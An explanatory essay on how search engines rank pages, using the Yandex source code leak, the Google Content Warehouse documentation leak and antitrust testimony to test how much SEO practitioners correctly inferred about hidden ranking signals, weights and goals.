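# What search engine optimization shows about inferring a hidden objective from outside

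## How search engines rank pages, and what outsiders try to infer

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of making web pages rank higher in search results. Its practitioners, also called SEOs, have to guess at much of what they need to know. Search companies publish general advice but keep the details of ranking secret, partly because people promoting poor pages would use them too. So for more than twenty years SEOs have compared pages that rank well with pages that rank badly, changed their own pages to see what happens, and combed patents for hints of what a search engine measures. Until 2023 almost nobody outside the companies could check their conclusions. Then two leaks and an antitrust trial made a good deal of inside information public.

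The history of SEO is a long test of how much of a system's hidden objective people can recover by watching it from outside. Auditors of AI models face a similar question when they look for goals that training may have instilled in a model. Search has the advantage that part of the answer is now public.

### From query to ranked list

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler downloads pages from a list of websites, follows their links to download more pages, and keeps returning because the web changes. The engine builds an index from these copies. The core of this index, like the index of a book, lists the pages on which each word occurs. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, testified in the antitrust case that Google's index held "maybe" 400 billion documents in 2020, according to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking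 works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*. He added that a bigger index is not necessarily better, since it can fill up with junk.

A search engine first identifies what the words in a query might mean. On a call with one of Google's expert witnesses, the Google engineer Pandu Nayak typed "james allan umass" and showed how the system expands "umass" to University of Massachusetts and allows for the spelling "Allen" (notes in the Justice Department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak*, 2025).

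To retrieve pages, the engine next scans the list for each word in the query and keeps the pages that appear on every list. The lists are too long to read in full, so Google puts the pages that are likely to be good near the top and stops once it has tens of thousands of matches. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) set the limit at 40,000 matching pages for the prototype they built at Stanford, which became Google.

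Then the engine scores the pages it has retrieved, using signals. A signal, which SEOs call a "ranking factor", is any quantity that a search engine computes about a page, site, query or user and may use in ranking. Google computes over 100 raw signals and combines them into top-level ones. A first pass cuts the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred. Slower machine-learning models then adjust the scores near the top. RankBrain, which dates from 2015, adjusts only the first 20 or 30 results, because running it on hundreds would take too much computation.

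In the final step, programs that Google engineers call twiddlers reorder the results that other parts of the system have already selected. Google also adjusts rankings with Navboost, a system that uses a stored record of which results users clicked for each query. Navboost cannot help a page that has no clicks yet.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) gives the approximate number of pages at each stage of a search: trillions available, hundreds of billions in the index, tens of thousands retrieved, several hundred ranked in detail, and about ten at the top of the results.

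An outsider can't easily tell why a page is missing from search results. It may have dropped out at any stage of the funnel, and the right remedy depends on the stage. Search Console, a Google tool for site owners, helps with the early stages by showing whether Google has indexed a page. But an indexed page can still be missing from results, and Google's guide for site owners lists several possible reasons, including irrelevance to the query and low quality, so the owner has to work out which one applies.

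### PageRank with three pages

PageRank is Google's original link-based score. It treats a link as something like an academic citation, and it counts a link from an important page for more than a link from an obscure one. That sounds circular, since a page's importance depends on the importance of the pages that link to it, but the arithmetic works out. Brin and Page gave this formula:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

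Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links from page T, and d is a damping factor, usually set to 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to.

Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Writing each page's letter for its score:

- A = 0.15 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.15 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.15 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

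Every page starts with a score of 1. Computing the right-hand sides with those scores gives 1.00 for A, 0.58 for B and 1.43 for C. The scores settle as the calculation is repeated, each time using the results of the previous round.

| Page | Links in | Links out | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (from C) | 2 | 1.16 |
| B | 1 (from A) | 1 | 0.64 |
| C | 2 (from A and B) | 1 | 1.19 |

A scores almost twice as high as B, though each has one incoming link and someone who only counted links would rate them equal. A's link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else, while B's link comes from A, which splits its score between two pages.

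Brin and Page also explained the scores by describing a surfer who clicks links at random and occasionally gets bored (here, 15% of the time) and jumps to a random page. Dividing each of the three scores by three gives the share of time this surfer spends on each page: about 39% on A, 21% on B and 40% on C.

Google still uses PageRank, though apparently not in its 1998 form. In the Justice Department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim, who started Google's page quality team, described it as a signal of a page's distance from a known good source, which feeds into a broader quality score. An SEO who carefully recomputed the 1998 formula today might well get a different quantity from the one Google now calls PageRank.

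### Four levels of a hidden objective

People who write about search usually use "the algorithm" to cover at least four different things: the input signals, the weights used to combine them, the target metric that engineers tune the system to improve, and the company's purpose for the system. An outsider can be right about one and wrong about another, for instance by knowing that links count but badly misjudging how much.

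PageRank is one input, and Q* (pronounced "Q star"), Google's internal name for its page and site quality score, is another. Inputs are the easiest level to learn about from a leak because engineers name them, but a name in a document does not prove that ranking depends on it. Mike King, who runs the SEO agency iPullRank, wrote in its *Secrets from the Algorithm* that many of the items in the Google documentation are ranking factors and many are not.

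Weights are harder to determine. In the 1998 prototype, a word in a page's title counted differently from the same word in small print, and repeating a word soon stopped helping. Brin and Page admitted that choosing the numbers was "something of a black art". Kim describes a more orderly process today. For most signals, engineers fit a curve to data such as page content, clicks and human raters' labels. The curve is often a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and the engineers have to decide where the steep part falls.

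SEO advice tends to leave out that a factor may help some pages and not others. If a signal passes through a sigmoid, the same improvement to a page can matter a great deal near the threshold and hardly at all elsewhere. Two SEOs could run honest tests of the same change, get opposite results, and both be right about their own pages. Nayak also described top-level signals as weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals, so raising a raw signal from 10 to 20 adds as much as raising it from 1,000 to 2,000.

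Google's main target metric is a score called IS, for information satisfaction. Human raters, who are contractors, grade search results under written guidelines, and engineers use the score to compare versions of the ranking. Nayak gave an example with a set of 15,000 queries, in which engineers change the ranking, collect grades for any ungraded results, and check whether the score rose. He said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Slides that the Justice Department (2023) used at trial describe Google also training several parts of its ranking on rating data, so the same kind of grades is used both to help set the ranking's weights and to evaluate them.

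In 2020 Google deliberately worsened its search results for about three months, by one IS point, or roughly twice the drop from removing Wikipedia. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66 to 0.99 percent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Google could let quality drop significantly without losing significant revenue. Nayak objected that a larger drop might drive users away much faster, and three months may be too short for people to change their habits. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the metric engineers work to raise can fall, at least for a while, with little effect on the money the company earns.

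Brin and Page predicted early on, in an appendix on advertising, that search engines funded by advertisers would favor them over users. They gave the example of an unnamed search engine that failed to return an airline's homepage when users searched for the airline's name, but showed an expensive ad the airline had bought for that query. Their own company, Google, went on to earn most of its revenue from advertising. Google says it doesn't accept payment to rank pages higher, which, if true, rules out the most direct form of bias. But nobody could tell from a list of ranking signals how much search quality the company would give up for more revenue.

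### Who the outsiders are, and what they gain

Site owners have the most direct stake in rankings, because a higher position brings visitors and often money. They see their own traffic and their Search Console data. SEO agencies see the same things for many clients at once. Tool vendors, which sell software to both groups, collect results pages for huge numbers of queries and can compare sites they don't run. Academics also study ranking, usually with less data and less reason to please a client. Spammers try to rank pages of little value to users. Kim recalled content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic.

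Outsiders have something close to black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. They can type any query, and they can change their own pages, which are also inputs. The output is an ordered list of results that varies with the searcher's location and can also vary with language and device. For example, a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and in Hong Kong.

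On the January 2025 call, Nayak opened a debugging window that listed the ten results with their scores on every top-level signal and their total scores. An outsider looking at the same ten links learns at most their order, not the scores behind it, and a twiddler may have changed that order after the scoring.

Imitating the ranking may be easier than explaining it. Nayak said that a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate certain Google signals and begin training a rival model. He had reason to stress how easy this would be, because Google was then resisting proposals that it share data with competitors. Even if he was right, the owner of a model that reproduced Google's order still would not learn from it which inputs produced that order, let alone what the engineers were aiming at.

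Outsiders can make money by being right about how Google ranks pages, but some make it more reliably by appearing right. A client who buys an SEO audit can rarely tell whether a rise in traffic came from the advice, a competitor's mistake or a change at Google. Hobo's *The Google Content Warehouse API Leak Decoded* (2025), by the SEO consultant Shaun Anderson, illustrates the incentive to appear right. The article includes an offer of an SEO audit and calls the Google leak a "stunning vindication" of experienced practitioners. Anderson also rightly warns that no one outside Google knows the multiplier on a given attribute. The two statements are compatible if the vindication concerns inputs and the warning concerns weights, but a prospective client may remember only the vindication. Semrush, a tool vendor, owns Search Engine Land, so even the trade press has a commercial interest in the subject.

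Spammers lose money when they are wrong about ranking and have little reason to publish when they are right, so some of the best outside knowledge of ranking has probably never appeared in print. Google's public statements cannot supply that knowledge, because the company has its own reasons to say little, including the wish to protect its results from manipulation.

### Checking claims against the disclosures

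Three bodies of inside evidence, the disclosures, make it possible to check outsiders' claims:

- In January 2023 someone published a large archive of source code from Yandex, the leading Russian search engine, including code used in ranking.
- In March 2024 an automated program copied internal Google documentation to a public code repository, and SEOs brought it to wide attention that May.
- Between September 2023, when the trial opened, and September 2025, when the judge ruled on remedies, the United States government's antitrust case against Google produced sworn testimony, internal documents and notes of calls with engineers.

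A claim counts as confirmed at a named level if a disclosure supports it at that level, contradicted if a disclosure supports the opposite, and undecided if no disclosure bears on it at that level, even if disclosures reveal a lot about other levels. Evidence about Yandex cannot settle a claim about Google, and a document from 2024 is weak evidence about how ranking worked in 2010.

Nayak and Kim both said in 2025 that Google uses PageRank, its link-based score, so that claim counts as confirmed at the level of inputs. The claim that PageRank makes up most of Google's measure of quality counts as contradicted at the level of weights. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) cites testimony from Google's expert James Allan that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself, as reported in PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals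 derived from webpage content*.

Kim named anchors, the links that point to a page, as one of three fundamental signals in a separate score for how well a page fits the query. The public version of his account doesn't include their share of that score, so it remains unclear whether links in general count for little.

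## The Yandex source code leak of 2023

The Yandex archive, the earliest of the disclosures, appeared on the hacking forum BreachForums in late January 2023. It contained roughly 45 gigabytes of source code for most of the company's services, including search, maps, mail and taxis. Yandex denied that it had been hacked and blamed a former employee.

The post dated the code to July 2022. Arseniy Shestakov, a software engineer who checked with current and former Yandex employees, thought February 2022 was more likely. In *The Yandex Leak*, the privacy engineer Kaileigh McCrea (2023) found test outputs from July in some of the files, so at least part of the archive is that recent.

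The archive lacked several things an outsider would have needed to rebuild Yandex's ranking. TechRadar's *Yandex caught scraping Google SEO code* (2023) reports that it did not include the company's anti-spam rules. Shestakov found almost no trained models in it, according to Candid.Technology's *Yandex source code repository leaked on hacking forum*. Mike King of iPullRank, who read the search code for Search Engine Land's *Yandex scrapes Google and other SEO learnings from the source code leak*, found some binary files that might be models, but the data and many of the files the code refers to were missing. A former Yandex engineer whose name appears on some of the ranking code said the archive had no "central folders", according to Russian Search News (2023).

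On January 31 Yandex (2023) confirmed the leak and apologized. It said the code was outdated and that some fragments had never run in its services. The company had an interest in making the leak look unimportant, but the same statement admitted that staff had sometimes fixed search problems by hand, such as by adjusting the filters for child pornography and insults. Outsiders could not check how much of the code was unused. The archive had no version history, so McCrea could work out what a piece of code would do but not whether Yandex had ever run it.

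### The factors and their first weights

SEOs first focused on one file, which the consultant Martin MacDonald shared within days of the leak. It lists 1,922 ranking factors. Each entry has a number, a name, some tags and usually a short description in Russian.

Many of the factors concern links. PageRank comes first in the list, and other entries record how old a link is or whether it comes from a homepage. LinkResearchTools, which sells link-analysis software, counted 146 factors that deal only with the text of links. Other factors measure how well a page's words match the query. Russian Search News found 33 that use BM25, a standard text-matching formula in which rare words count for more than common ones and each repetition of a word adds less than the last. Others track user behavior, including clicks, time spent on a page, and visits recorded by Metrika, Yandex's analytics tool for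 site owners. Some factors measure a site's reliability, for example by how many of its addresses return errors.

King searched the rest of the code and found 17,854 factors in all, plus about 2,000 in what look like engineers' experiments. This larger total isn't a better count of the factors that decide an ordinary web ranking. Christoph Cemper, the founder of LinkResearchTools, told Search Engine Journal that friends had seen 3,186 factors for image search and 2,314 for video search. If King's total includes these image and video factors, they make up almost a third of it.

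King had assumed that the archive held no weights. Then Ryan Jones, another SEO, pulled 257 of them from a file called nav_linear.h. A selection:

| What the factor measures | Initial weight |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the query and the site's domain name | +0.564 |
| Clicks on the site in searches that contain its most important word | +0.345 |
| Domain ends in .com | +0.276 |
| PageRank | +0.183 |
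| Query words in the page's header | −0.013 |
| Page is a shop | −0.134 |
| Newness of the page | −0.207 |
| Any advertising on the page | −0.251 |

Yandex computes the first of these by writing the query in Latin letters, splitting it into three-letter strings and comparing them with the domain name. The example in the code is a search for the Chelyabinsk lottery and the domain name "chelloto", which share strings such as "che" and "lot".

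King drew practical advice from the list, including to play word games with the domain name and make sure it's a .com. But the "nav" in the file's name may stand for "navigational", which is what search engineers call a query from a user looking for a particular site. A formula for such queries would reward a strong match between the query and the domain name. If this guess about the name is right, the weights are little evidence of how Yandex ranked pages for other searches, such as one for a recipe.

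King also advised site owners to update old pages rather than make new ones, citing the negative weight on the newness factor. The factor is 1 for a page dated today and 0 for a page at least ten years old, so the weight favors old pages. But the advice could backfire if an update changed the page's date, because that would raise the factor and lower the page's score.

### Why a list of weights is not the formula

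A linear formula like the one in nav_linear.h gives each factor one weight, so raising a factor by a given amount has the same effect on any page's score. King inferred that Yandex used this formula only in a first pass, to select pages for closer scoring. MatrixNet, a machine-learning method that Yandex introduced in 2009, did the closer scoring.

In *Machine Learning In Search Quality*, presented at a research conference, the Yandex co-founder Ilya Segalovich (2010) explained that MatrixNet builds decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to a page and a query, then adds a number to the score based on the results. MatrixNet adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For the pages at the very top, Yandex was prepared to use up to a million trees.

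A hypothetical tree tests whether the page carries ads and whether the user wants to buy something. When the user isn't shopping, the tree adds 0.3 to the score of a page without ads and subtracts 0.2 from the score of a page with them. When the user is shopping, it adds 0.1 without ads and 0.2 with them. Ads then lower a page's score by 0.5 in the first case and raise it by 0.1 in the second, so advertising has no single weight. With thousands of trees, even someone who had the whole formula would need to compute the effect of ads separately for each page and query.

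Comparing sizes gives some idea of how much the list of weights leaves out. At eight bytes each, 257 weights take up about two kilobytes. According to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), Yandex reported that its ranking formula had grown from 20 bytes in 2006 to 280 megabytes by September 2010. That is more than 100,000 times the size of the list. Segalovich named the "opacity" of the results as a drawback of machine learning, so the formula was hard to read even for Yandex.

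King also found 315 factors with thresholds above which Yandex treats a page as over-optimized, and 39 of these factors have initial weights. An SEO who saw a positive weight and kept raising that factor might eventually exceed its threshold.

Outsiders didn't need a leak to learn Yandex's target metric. Segalovich's slides gave it in full. It is called pFound, an estimate of the probability that a user finds a satisfactory answer while reading down the results, and Yandex had optimized its ranking for it since 2007:

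pFound = pRel1 + (1 − pBreak) × (1 − pRel1) × pRel2 + (1 − pBreak)² × (1 − pRel1) × (1 − pRel2) × pRel3 + …

Here pRel1 is the chance that the first result satisfies the user, pRel2 is the chance for the second, and so on, while pBreak is the chance that the user gives up after each result. A result adds to pFound only if the user has not already found an answer or given up. Suppose pBreak is 0.15 and there are two results, one that satisfies 60% of users and one that satisfies 20%. With the better result first, pFound is 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.668. With the worse one first, it is 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.608. Yandex also explained publicly, in *Search Quality*, that paid assessors judge sample results and that the system learns its formula from their judgments.

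Yandex replaced MatrixNet with a successor, CatBoost, in 2017, so even this account was out of date by 2023. But the leaked code still refers to MatrixNet by name.

### How many factors were in use

Engineers had tagged many of the 1,922 entries as out of date in some way, and analysts' counts of the rest differed widely. *Yandex code leak reveals ranking factors*, by the German tool vendor SISTRIX, excluded every entry with any of four tags.

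| Analyst | Entries removed | Factors left |
|---|---|---|
| SISTRIX | 999 deprecated, 242 unused, 149 unimplemented, 115 removed | 417 |
| Russian Search News | 988 deprecated, 244 unused | about 690 |
| LinkResearchTools | 149 unused, 115 removed | 1,658 |

Most of the gap comes from the word "deprecated". Programmers use it for a component that new code should avoid but old code may still depend on, while in ordinary speech it suggests something abandoned. Cemper quoted the definition in the Yandex code, "the factor shall not be used anywhere, but it is still computed". According to the definition, existing formulas may still contain the factor. Cemper was therefore right about the meaning of the tag, and SISTRIX subtracted too much.

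But Cemper's own total seems to rest on mixed-up labels. LinkResearchTools labelled 242 entries "deprecated", while SISTRIX and Russian Search News both found about a thousand, and SISTRIX gives 242 as the number of unused entries. Putting SISTRIX's 999 deprecated factors back gives 1,416, not 1,658. Even that figure is correct only if no entry carries two of the tags. An entry can have several (the one for MatrixNet has seven), and subtracting the count for each tag removes a doubly tagged entry twice.

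Deprecated factors could keep a place in a formula. *Yandex Data Leak* (Taylor, 2023) lists SpamKarma, which estimates how likely a host is to be spam, as deprecated, yet it has a weight in nav_linear.h. Yandex's own count also gives the higher figure a little support. The company cited 1,500 ranking factors when it launched a new algorithm in 2016, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Yandex Palekh Algorithm Catches The Long Tail With Machine Learning*, but that was six years before the leaked code, and the company may have counted differently.

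So the number of factors in use was probably between about 417 and 1,416. Nobody can narrow that range from the list, because it depends on which factors the trained formulas used, and those formulas were missing. Some entries also overlap. Yandex Explorer's *TG_FORMULA_2245_DEP_2*, a page from a tool for browsing the factors, lists number 1271 as a copy of an old version of number 294, the domain-name factor at the top of the weights. Engineers added the copy for one later stage of ranking. The analysts had the engineers' own names, tags and comments, far more than SEOs usually get, and their counts still differed by a factor of four.

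### SEO beliefs and the code

The code supported much of what SEOs believed about the inputs to Yandex's ranking. It included factors for link age, a page's distance from the homepage, server errors and the average quality of a whole site. It also included many factors for clicks and dwell time (the time a user spends on a page after clicking), although Taylor found that 63 of the 102 dwell-time factors were deprecated.

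Some of this took little inference. Yandex had written in 2011 that it used clicks in ranking, and it penalized sites that faked them. Yandex's *Meta tags*, a help page for site owners, says that the keywords tag, a hidden list of terms in a page's code, can influence relevance. Taylor, who specializes in Russian search, found that a guide to Yandex written two years earlier mostly still applied. The guide's accuracy is only weak evidence of how much people can learn by watching from outside, because the guide drew partly on Yandex's own announcements.

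Several of the initial weights contradict common beliefs. Fresh pages and query words in headers both have negative weights, although SEOs generally expect them to help. Another factor rewards a site whose domain doesn't end in .ru, even though one might expect a Russian search engine to favor Russian domains. These weights belong only to the first-cut formula. MatrixNet could reverse any of their effects later, so the beliefs may or may not hold for the final ranking.

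Early readers also took the leak to confirm things it didn't. In a widely read thread that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, the SEO Alex Buraks reported that the best web address contains up to three words from the query. Taylor found that this factor was deprecated. LinkResearchTools announced that Yandex used BM25 instead of TF-IDF, an older way of weighting words that many SEO tools rely on, but King found both in the code.

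A factor's absence from the list is harder to interpret. King thought the leak should end SEOs' belief that search engines reward a high ratio of text to code. Other readers looked for factors about author biographies, which some SEOs add to pages to signal expertise, and found none. Yet Yandex had used topic experts to train neural networks in 2019, so expertise could affect the ranking even if no factor is explicitly about it. The archive was also incomplete, so it can't rule out much.

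Russian SEOs raised a complaint about Yandex's purpose that no list of ranking factors could settle. They asked why Yandex goes to such trouble over the quality of everyone else's services if it pins its own to the top of the page. In October 2022, the ticket seller Kassir had already claimed 328 million rubles from Yandex for customers it said it had lost because Yandex put its own services first.

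### From Yandex to Google

Most Western SEOs who read the code had little interest in ranking on Yandex and hoped to learn about Google. The Drum (2023) noted that John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, commented on the SEOs' reaction but not on whether the two engines work alike.

The argument for applying the findings to Google is that the two companies have engineers and tools in common. King found a few hundred engineers on LinkedIn who had worked at both companies, but did not know how many had worked on search. Yandex also uses software that Google released to the public, such as BERT, a language model that helps match queries to pages. Jones argued that the two companies would use different factors and weights but very similar methods for analyzing text and links.

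That is reasonable for methods, since both companies draw on the same published research. Shared research gives much less support to claims about a particular factor, let alone its weight. Even analogies between whole systems can mislead. Buraks called MatrixNet Yandex's counterpart to RankBrain, but Search Engine Journal pointed out that MatrixNet came six years earlier and did far more.

Yandex also copied from Google directly. The code contains programs that extract every part of a Google results page, and 83 factors have Google in their names. This is not strong evidence that the two search engines work alike, because a company can feed Google's rankings into its own system without knowing how Google produced them. If Yandex did so, its results could resemble Google's even if the two used quite different signals.

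In practice, Google and Yandex return quite different results. A 2020 study of searches about Covid-19 found negligible overlap between their first 50 results, according to Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines*. Even Google and Bing shared only about 10% in that study. For trending searches in Russia, *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) found that Russian state-affiliated outlets supplied 7.74% of the articles on Google's first page and 3.73% on Yandex's. The companies may also index different pages or weight the same signals differently, so different results don't prove that they use different signals. But the differences make it risky to assume that a change which helps on one engine will help on the other.

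Inferring Google's ranking methods from the Yandex code could produce right or wrong conclusions. Someone who concluded from the code that Google also adjusts rankings by clicks would have been right, as testimony about Navboost later confirmed. The same reasoning about the keywords tag would have failed, because Google had said in 2009 that it ignores the tag in web ranking.

SISTRIX wrote that many assumptions about Google appear in the Yandex code, and considered this "a good indication", though not confirmation, that they are correct. But a list of 1,922 factors, including the number of slashes in an address and the share of pronouns in the text, will match many beliefs about Google whether or not they are true. King suggested using the factors as hypotheses to test on Google itself. This avoids treating a match as evidence, but SEOs would still have to choose which of several thousand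 hypotheses to test.

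## The Google documentation leak of 2024

Mike King, who analyzed both the Google and Yandex leaks, wrote for iPullRank that the Yandex archive contained source code without the thinking behind it, while the Google documents contained some of the thinking but no code. The documents describe an application programming interface (API), the set of commands and data formats that one program uses to get data from another. In SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024), Rand Fishkin compared them to a library's card catalogue, which employees can use to find out what is available and how to get it.

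### How the documents became public

Google publishes free code libraries that help outside programmers use its cloud services. In March 2024 an automated program added documentation for an internal system, the Content Warehouse, to the public library for a related product. Hexdocs, a site that publishes documentation for such libraries, automatically copied it. Google removed the documents from its repository on May 7, but the Hexdocs copy stayed online.

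Sources differ on when the documents first appeared. King and Fishkin both give March 27. Hobo's *The Google Content Warehouse Leak 2024* gives March 13 and notes that some reports give March 29. The earliest date fits the release records best. Hex (2024), the registry that Hexdocs serves, lists releases of the library on March 15, 17 and 28 and on May 7, the last as version 0.5.0. Internal attributes already appear in version 0.2.0, which must be the March 15 release if the version numbers run in order. The documents were therefore probably public for more than seven weeks, and March 27 is more likely the date of an update.

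Erfan Azimi, who runs an SEO agency, emailed Fishkin about the documents on May 5 and asked to remain anonymous. Fishkin had co-founded Moz, which sells SEO software, but had left the field six years earlier. After a video call with Azimi on May 24, Fishkin asked former Google employees to look at the documents and asked King to help interpret them. Two of the former employees thought the documents looked genuine, though one had never had access to that code. King spent about 12 hours on the documents over a holiday weekend, and he and Fishkin published their analyses on May 27. Azimi identified himself publicly the next day.

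Search Engine Journal objected at first that there was no proof the data came from Google Search. Google confirmed on May 29 that the documents were real, according to Rappler's *Google confirms leak search algorithm documentation*. The company also warned against "inaccurate assumptions about Search based on out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Nearly 2500 leaked search documents are real says Google*. The warning was reasonable, but it could apply to any of the attributes, so it doesn't help anyone judge a particular one.

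### Names and short descriptions

The documents contain 14,014 attributes in 2,596 modules. An attribute is a single item of data, such as the date on a page, and a module is a group of related attributes. Each entry gives a name, a data type such as "integer" and, often, a sentence or two of description. The documents don't include scoring functions or weights.

The total is not a count of ranking factors, because some modules belong to YouTube, Google Books or an internal calendar. The full list also includes a structure for sending notifications to users and another for the verdicts of an abuse-detection system.

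Many descriptions refer to internal pages that only Google employees can open, and some attributes have no description. In one module about site quality, 18 of the 56 attributes have none, including "nsr", the score that the module is apparently named after. NSR is more likely a rating of sites than a way of finding pages by meaning, because in another module Google describes a related attribute as "Site rank computed for host-level sitechunks". It would be the latter if the letters stood for "Neural Semantic Retrieval", as King guessed.

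It is also hard to tell which attributes were in use. The latest date Fishkin could find in the documents was August 2023. Engineers had marked some attributes as deprecated, and Fishkin took this as a strong sign that the unmarked ones were still active. That inference is fair for the attributes as a group but risky for any one of them, because engineers may not mark everything they stop using. Fishkin also acknowledged that Google might have made some attributes available and never used them.

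Occasionally a description makes clear whether Google uses the data for ranking. For one module about how pages load, Google states that it uses the data for ranking changes but does not use certain safety conditions. Outsiders would need a statement like that for every attribute they cite. The descriptions of the three most disputed attributes range from fairly explicit to almost empty.

### Site-wide authority

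Many SEOs believed that Google scores whole websites and that a new page on a respected site therefore starts with an advantage. Domain Authority is Moz's own estimate of a site's ability to rank, but SEOs also came to use the name for the general idea of a sitewide score.

Google's representatives denied that the company had such a score. In October 2016 John Mueller said that "we don't have anything like a website authority score", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On Sitewide Ranking Scores & How They May Be Used* (2016). Later that month Gary Illyes, also of Google, wrote on Twitter that Google doesn't really have "overall domain authority".

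The leaked documents include an attribute called siteAuthority, which Google describes as "converted from quality_nsr.SiteAuthority, applied in Qstar". Qstar is Q*, Google's quality score. This description is much better evidence than the name alone, because "applied in" confirms that Google computed something it called site authority and used it as an input when judging quality. The description doesn't show how Google computed it, whether it depended on links as many SEOs assumed, or how much it counted.

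The denials are easier to defend when read alongside Google's other statements. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirms They Do Use Site Authority Signals For New Pages* (2016) reported Mueller's statement that Google does "look at a website overall" for some purposes, such as placing a new page it knows nothing about. Seven months later, Mueller denied that Google had a website authority score, and in the same answer he explained how a sitewide score would apply to every page of a site.

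Google engineer Paul Haahr explained in Search Engine Land's *How Google measures the authority of web pages* why Google had reason to avoid the word "authority" for whole sites. Sites like YouTube and Twitter host the work of many people, he said, so Google would rather ask how authoritative each user is than how authoritative the site is.

An interviewer got a more informative answer by asking a broader question. In Brainlabs' *John Mueller interview at SearchLove*, the interviewer pointed out that Google could truthfully deny using Domain Authority because it is Moz's product, then asked whether Google had a similar concept. Mueller confirmed that Google has metrics for whole domains that "map into similar things" and that new content on a domain at first inherits some of them.

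So Illyes's denial can be true if he meant Moz's score or a single number that decides how a whole site ranks. Mueller's denial is harder to defend, because "anything like" seems to include a score named siteAuthority. It could still have been true in 2016 if Google added the score later, since the 2024 documents don't show when Google began using an attribute.

The belief in site-wide signals was right, but it is a poor example of what people can learn by watching rankings, because Google had publicly confirmed the main part of it eight years before the leak.

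### The sandbox for new sites

According to the sandbox hypothesis, Google keeps new websites from ranking well for some time after they launch. In August 2019 someone asked Mueller on Twitter how long a new website usually takes to get out of the sandbox. Mueller replied, "There is no sandbox."

The relevant attribute is hostAge, which records when Google first saw any page on a site. Google's description of it includes this sentence: "These data are used in twiddler to sandbox fresh spam in serving time." Twiddlers act after the main scoring, so the description gives both the attribute's use and the stage of ranking where it applies.

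King concluded that "there is a sandbox after all". But the description mentions fresh spam, not new sites in general, and it can be read in two ways. Google might hold back a new site only if it has already identified the page as probable spam, or it might hold back every new site until it has enough evidence that the site isn't spam. If an honest bakery and a seller of fake watches launch websites on the same day, only the watch seller is held back under the first reading, and Mueller's answer was accurate. Under the second, the bakery has to wait too, so his answer was false.

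Google stores the date as the number of days since the end of 2005 and sets all earlier dates to zero, so a site from 1998 and one from 2004 have the same value. This is weak evidence that the system is aimed at new sites rather than rewarding age in general.

The observations behind the hypothesis don't show which reading is right either. New sites often rank poorly for months, but they probably would even without a sandbox, because they have few links and Navboost can't help pages that no one has clicked. An SEO who watched the bakery's site rank poorly couldn't tell whether Google was deliberately delaying it or just had little evidence in its favor.

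The documents therefore confirm that Google used a site's age against new spam, but whether it held back new sites in general remains unclear. Fishkin reported that Google had also denied collecting or considering a domain's age, and hostAge is hard to reconcile with such a broad denial.

### Chrome data

SEOs also suspected that Google ranks sites partly by how people browse in Chrome, its web browser. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, said that Google didn't use Chrome data in its ordinary search results, and Mueller later said much the same.

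In the documents, Google describes the attribute chromeInTotal only as "Site-level Chrome views". Its place in a module about site quality only weakly suggests a role in ranking, because the module also holds ordinary records such as a site's address and language. Google describes a neighboring attribute, clutterScore, as a signal in Q* that penalizes sites for loading many distracting or annoying resources, but it states no such use for chromeInTotal. The chromeInTotal entry is therefore good evidence that Google counted Chrome visits to sites, but weak evidence that it used those counts to rank them.

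Utsav Gandhi, writing for the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, asked why Google would collect data on the age of a website if it doesn't use it, and raised the same doubt about data from Chrome. The question is a good one, but ranking is only one possible use. Google might use a count of visits to evaluate a new version of its ranking, to decide how often to crawl a site, or in another product.

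The documents suggest one such use, which is choosing sitelinks, the extra links to a site's main pages that sometimes appear beneath a result. Google lists three signals with Chrome in their names among those for choosing sitelinks. It notes that this record of the signals is "currently intended only for debugging", which limits what engineers should do with the record but doesn't mean that the sitelinks score was only a test. Fishkin found another entry in which a site's top addresses are those with the highest score for what appear to be clicks in Chrome. If Google picks sitelinks this way, it uses Chrome data in search, though not necessarily to decide which site comes first.

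King also cited an internal presentation from May 2016, which had leaked separately. It lists "Chrome Visits (soon)" as a source for a system that reacts to sudden interest in a topic. The presentation is direct evidence of a plan to use Chrome data in search, but it doesn't show that Google carried out the plan.

In its office hours for site owners, Google (2022) said that its "page experience ranking factor" uses Core Web Vitals, which measure how quickly pages load and respond and are gathered from Chrome users. Any claim that Google used no Chrome data in ranking was therefore false by then. Google may still be right to deny that it ranks sites by how many Chrome users visit them, and chromeInTotal doesn't show whether it does.

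### The charge that Google lied

King wrote that "lied" was a harsh word but the only accurate one. He applied it to these three denials and to another about clicks, on which there is sworn testimony. Google's spokesperson didn't respond to the accusation, according to heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes*.

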